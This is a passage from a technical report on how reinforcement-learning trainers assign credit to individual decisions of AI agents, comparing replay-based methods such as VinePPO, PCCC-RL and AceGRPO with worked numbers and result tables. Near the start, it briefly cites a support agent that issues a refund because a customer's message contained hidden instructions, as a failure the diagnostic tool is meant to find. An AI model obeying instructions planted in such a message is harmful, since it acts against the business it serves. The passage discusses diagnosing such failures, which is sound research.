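Suppose the agent can notice the bug only at turn 17, and does so half the time. In the recorded run it missed the bug and scored 0.6. Redrawing turn 17 raises the average score to 0.7. Redrawing turn 3, where the agent only listed some files, raises it by the same amount, because continuing from there redraws turn 17 as well. Redrawing turn 25 leaves the score at 0.6, because the agent can no longer catch the bug by then.

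Shah blames the last step at which redrawing still makes a significant difference, which here is turn 17. The tool built on this rule is meant to diagnose failures, such as a support agent issuing a refund because a customer's message contained hidden instructions. Language-model judges that only read transcripts find the responsible step about 14% of the time on one benchmark of such failures.

Shah tested the tool on small artificial processes where the right answer was known. It found the decisive step in one. For a joint failure, it split the credit between two steps as 0.44 and 0.45 and gave a third step about zero; the exact total was 0.91. These tests show that the calculation works, but they involve no real experiments. Shah also excludes tools with lasting side effects.

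The rule is less reliable when scores are noisy. If 23 irrelevant turns follow the decisive one, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking significant by luck, there is a 69% chance that at least one will, and the rule will then pick the wrong turn. A developer would need a stricter threshold or more continuations.

VinePPO avoids the problem by comparing the average reward of two sets of fresh continuations, one started before the turn and one after it. The average is 0.7 both before and after the agent lists the files, so that turn gets zero credit. It falls from 0.7 to 0.6 when the agent misses the bug in turn 17, so that turn gets −0.1.

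### Checking a few decisions and predicting the rest

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines replays with a predictor. Its method, PCCC-RL, trains an agent to answer questions that require evidence from several passages. The agent can search, read a passage, verify a claim or give its final answer. It scores 1 only if both the answer and the full set of supporting passages are correct.

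A model trained on earlier replays predicts the credit d for every decision. The trainer then replays each decision with probability q and corrects the prediction if it does:

$$\hat\Delta = d + \frac{S}{q}\,(D - d)$$

S is 1 if the trainer replays the decision and 0 otherwise, and D is the difference in score between the agent's action and the alternative. Suppose the predicted credit is 0.3, the true value is 0.1, and the trainer replays a quarter of such decisions. For the three quarters that aren't replayed, the credit stays at 0.3. For the rest, it becomes, on average, 0.3 + 4 × (0.1 − 0.3) = −0.5. The overall average is 0.1, the true value, so the predictor's error cancels out.

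The drawback is that corrections are occasionally large. If the trainer replayed only one decision in 20, the corrected credit in this example would be −3.7. Corrected credits are right on average only if the trainer freezes the predictor before seeing the new replays and gives every decision some chance of being replayed.

The alternative must also depend only on what the agent knew before acting. If the trainer chose the alternative based on the agent's action, it might compare bad actions with even worse alternatives and so give the bad actions positive credit.

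PCCC-RL chooses q in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{influence on the update} \times \text{expected squared error of the prediction}}{\text{cost of the replay}}}$$

subject to a minimum and a maximum. A decision whose replay takes four times as much compute is therefore half as likely to get one. This would steer a research agent's replays towards its shorter experiments, although the corrections keep the average credit right for the others.

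| Training method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---:|---:|
| No replays | 51.8% | 31.0% |
| Replays used only to train a predictor | 52.5% | 33.0% |
| C3, adapted to this task | 55.8% | 35.9% |
| PCCC-RL | 56.7% | 36.8% |

All four methods generated the same amount of text on these two sets of questions, but PCCC-RL used 15% more processor time than training without replays. The second and last rows make the most informative comparison, because both methods ran the same number of replays. The benefit took many updates to appear. After a single update from the same starting point, the difference between corrected and uncorrected credit was too small to detect. PCCC-RL also lost its lead on MuSiQue at the largest compute budget, and nearly all of it when 20% of the automatic verdicts used to compute the scores were wrong, because replays can't correct a faulty reward.

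### One replay or another episode?

The money for a replay could instead pay for more ordinary episodes. The previous section's example, in which only one of 40 turns matters, shows when a replay is the better use of the money. Giving every turn in an ordinary episode the same credit adds noise with a variance of 0.79, and averaging over N episodes divides that variance by N.

In a replay, the credit for a turn is half the difference in score between its two options. The variance of this credit is 0.005. For turns before the bug fix it is 0.01, because the continuations redraw the fix as well. Each replayed turn takes two more experiments. The table assumes that the trainer always replays the bug fix and gives no credit to turns it doesn't replay.

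| Turns replayed | Experiments | Noise with replays | Noise with ordinary episodes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3 | 0.005 | 0.263 |
| 6 | 13 | 0.030–0.055 | 0.061 |
| 9 | 19 | 0.045–0.085 | 0.042 |
| 40 | 81 | 0.28 | 0.010 |

Compared with running more episodes, replaying only the right turn is about 50 times better, while replaying every turn is almost 30 times worse. The two methods are about equal when six to eight turns are replayed. For a research agent, replay is therefore worthwhile only if the trainer already has a good idea of which few decisions mattered.

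*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) chooses which decision to change by asking the model what answer it currently expects at several points in its reasoning. It then branches just before the step where that expectation changes most. The questions add about 1% to the compute for each step in mathematics and under 5% in programming. A research agent's trainer could similarly use an outcome predictor and replay the turns where the predicted score jumps, but this would miss important decisions that barely change the prediction.

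Rerunning only what comes after the decision also saves compute. Zhao and colleagues compare the costs of K continuations, where C_p is the cost of the work before the decision and C_c the cost of the work after it:

$$C_p + K\,C_c \quad\text{instead of}\quad K\,(C_p + C_c)$$

If an agent runs five experiments before a decision and one after it, eight continuations from that decision take 13 experiments and cost $128, instead of the 48 experiments and $472 for eight full runs. If the decision comes before all six experiments, both methods take 48. In C3, for example, two plans with four solutions per plan take ten messages instead of the 16 in eight separate runs, but if each solution were an experiment, both methods would run eight experiments.

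Replays that use fewer tokens overall can still need more computation for experiments. In *ASCT*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) train an agent to choose among fixed options for retrieving documents, and continue each replay with simple search rules instead of the agent. Their trained agent did better than one trained with VinePPO, and the replays used 50% fewer tokens. That reduction came entirely from not running the agent. The tokens used to carry out the chosen actions rose by 41%, and for a research agent those actions would be the experiments.

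### Reruns of machine-learning experiments

No published work appears to train an agent on machine-learning experiments with ablations, or with replays that continue to the end of the episode. The closest methods return to a saved state but stop after the next experiment.

*ML-Agent* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collects states from prerecorded trajectories. Its 7-billion-parameter agent proposes one action from a saved state, and the trainer runs it. The reward is the change in the score divided by the gap between the starting score and the best human score. The researchers chose this design because sampling a whole trajectory can take hours.

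Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AceGRPO*, add every program the agent writes during training to the pool of saved states. The agent proposes eight alternatives from each chosen state, and GRPO compares the results. These alternatives share the same code and history, so the comparison is fair. The trainer favours states with a high value of

standard deviation of the last rewards × (1 − their mean)

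States from which every attempt crashes, or every attempt scores well, therefore get a low priority.

After 400 updates, the agent's medal rate on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench-lite had risen from 27% to 52%. With the same number of updates, standard GRPO reached 35%, and the method without its rule for choosing states reached 43%. The trained agent's medal rate varied by about nine points between repeated tests, so the rule's contribution is uncertain, but the 17-point gain over standard GRPO is less likely to be due to chance.

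Stopping after one experiment uses less compute, but it measures only a decision's immediate effect. In the brain-activity competition described earlier, the first two variants of an image network made the score worse, yet the approach eventually produced the best result. A one-step reward would have discouraged both variants. Replays to the end of the episode could credit them if the agent continuing the work was good enough to make the approach succeed.

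Related projects rerun experiments for other purposes. *LLMZero* (2026) branches real training runs by changing their settings partway through to find a good training schedule, but it doesn't train the agent. *SPROUT* (2026) trains software agents on groups of eight attempts, two started from the beginning and three restarted from partway through each of those two. If both original attempts fail, a reviewer that has seen the test results chooses where to restart and suggests a correction. This teaches the agent to recover from mistakes, but it doesn't fairly measure the original decision's value, because the reviewer picks the alternative after seeing the outcome.

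The evidence that full replays improve training therefore comes from mathematics and question answering, where a continuation takes seconds. For machine-learning experiments, a more affordable first use of replays would be to check a cheaper source of credit, such as the weights that Faraday's judge gives to turns. Replaying 40 decisions, with one continuation for each of two options, would require 80 of the 25-minute experiments and cost about $790. No single comparison would be reliable, but together they could show whether turns with high weights tend to have larger effects than turns with low weights.
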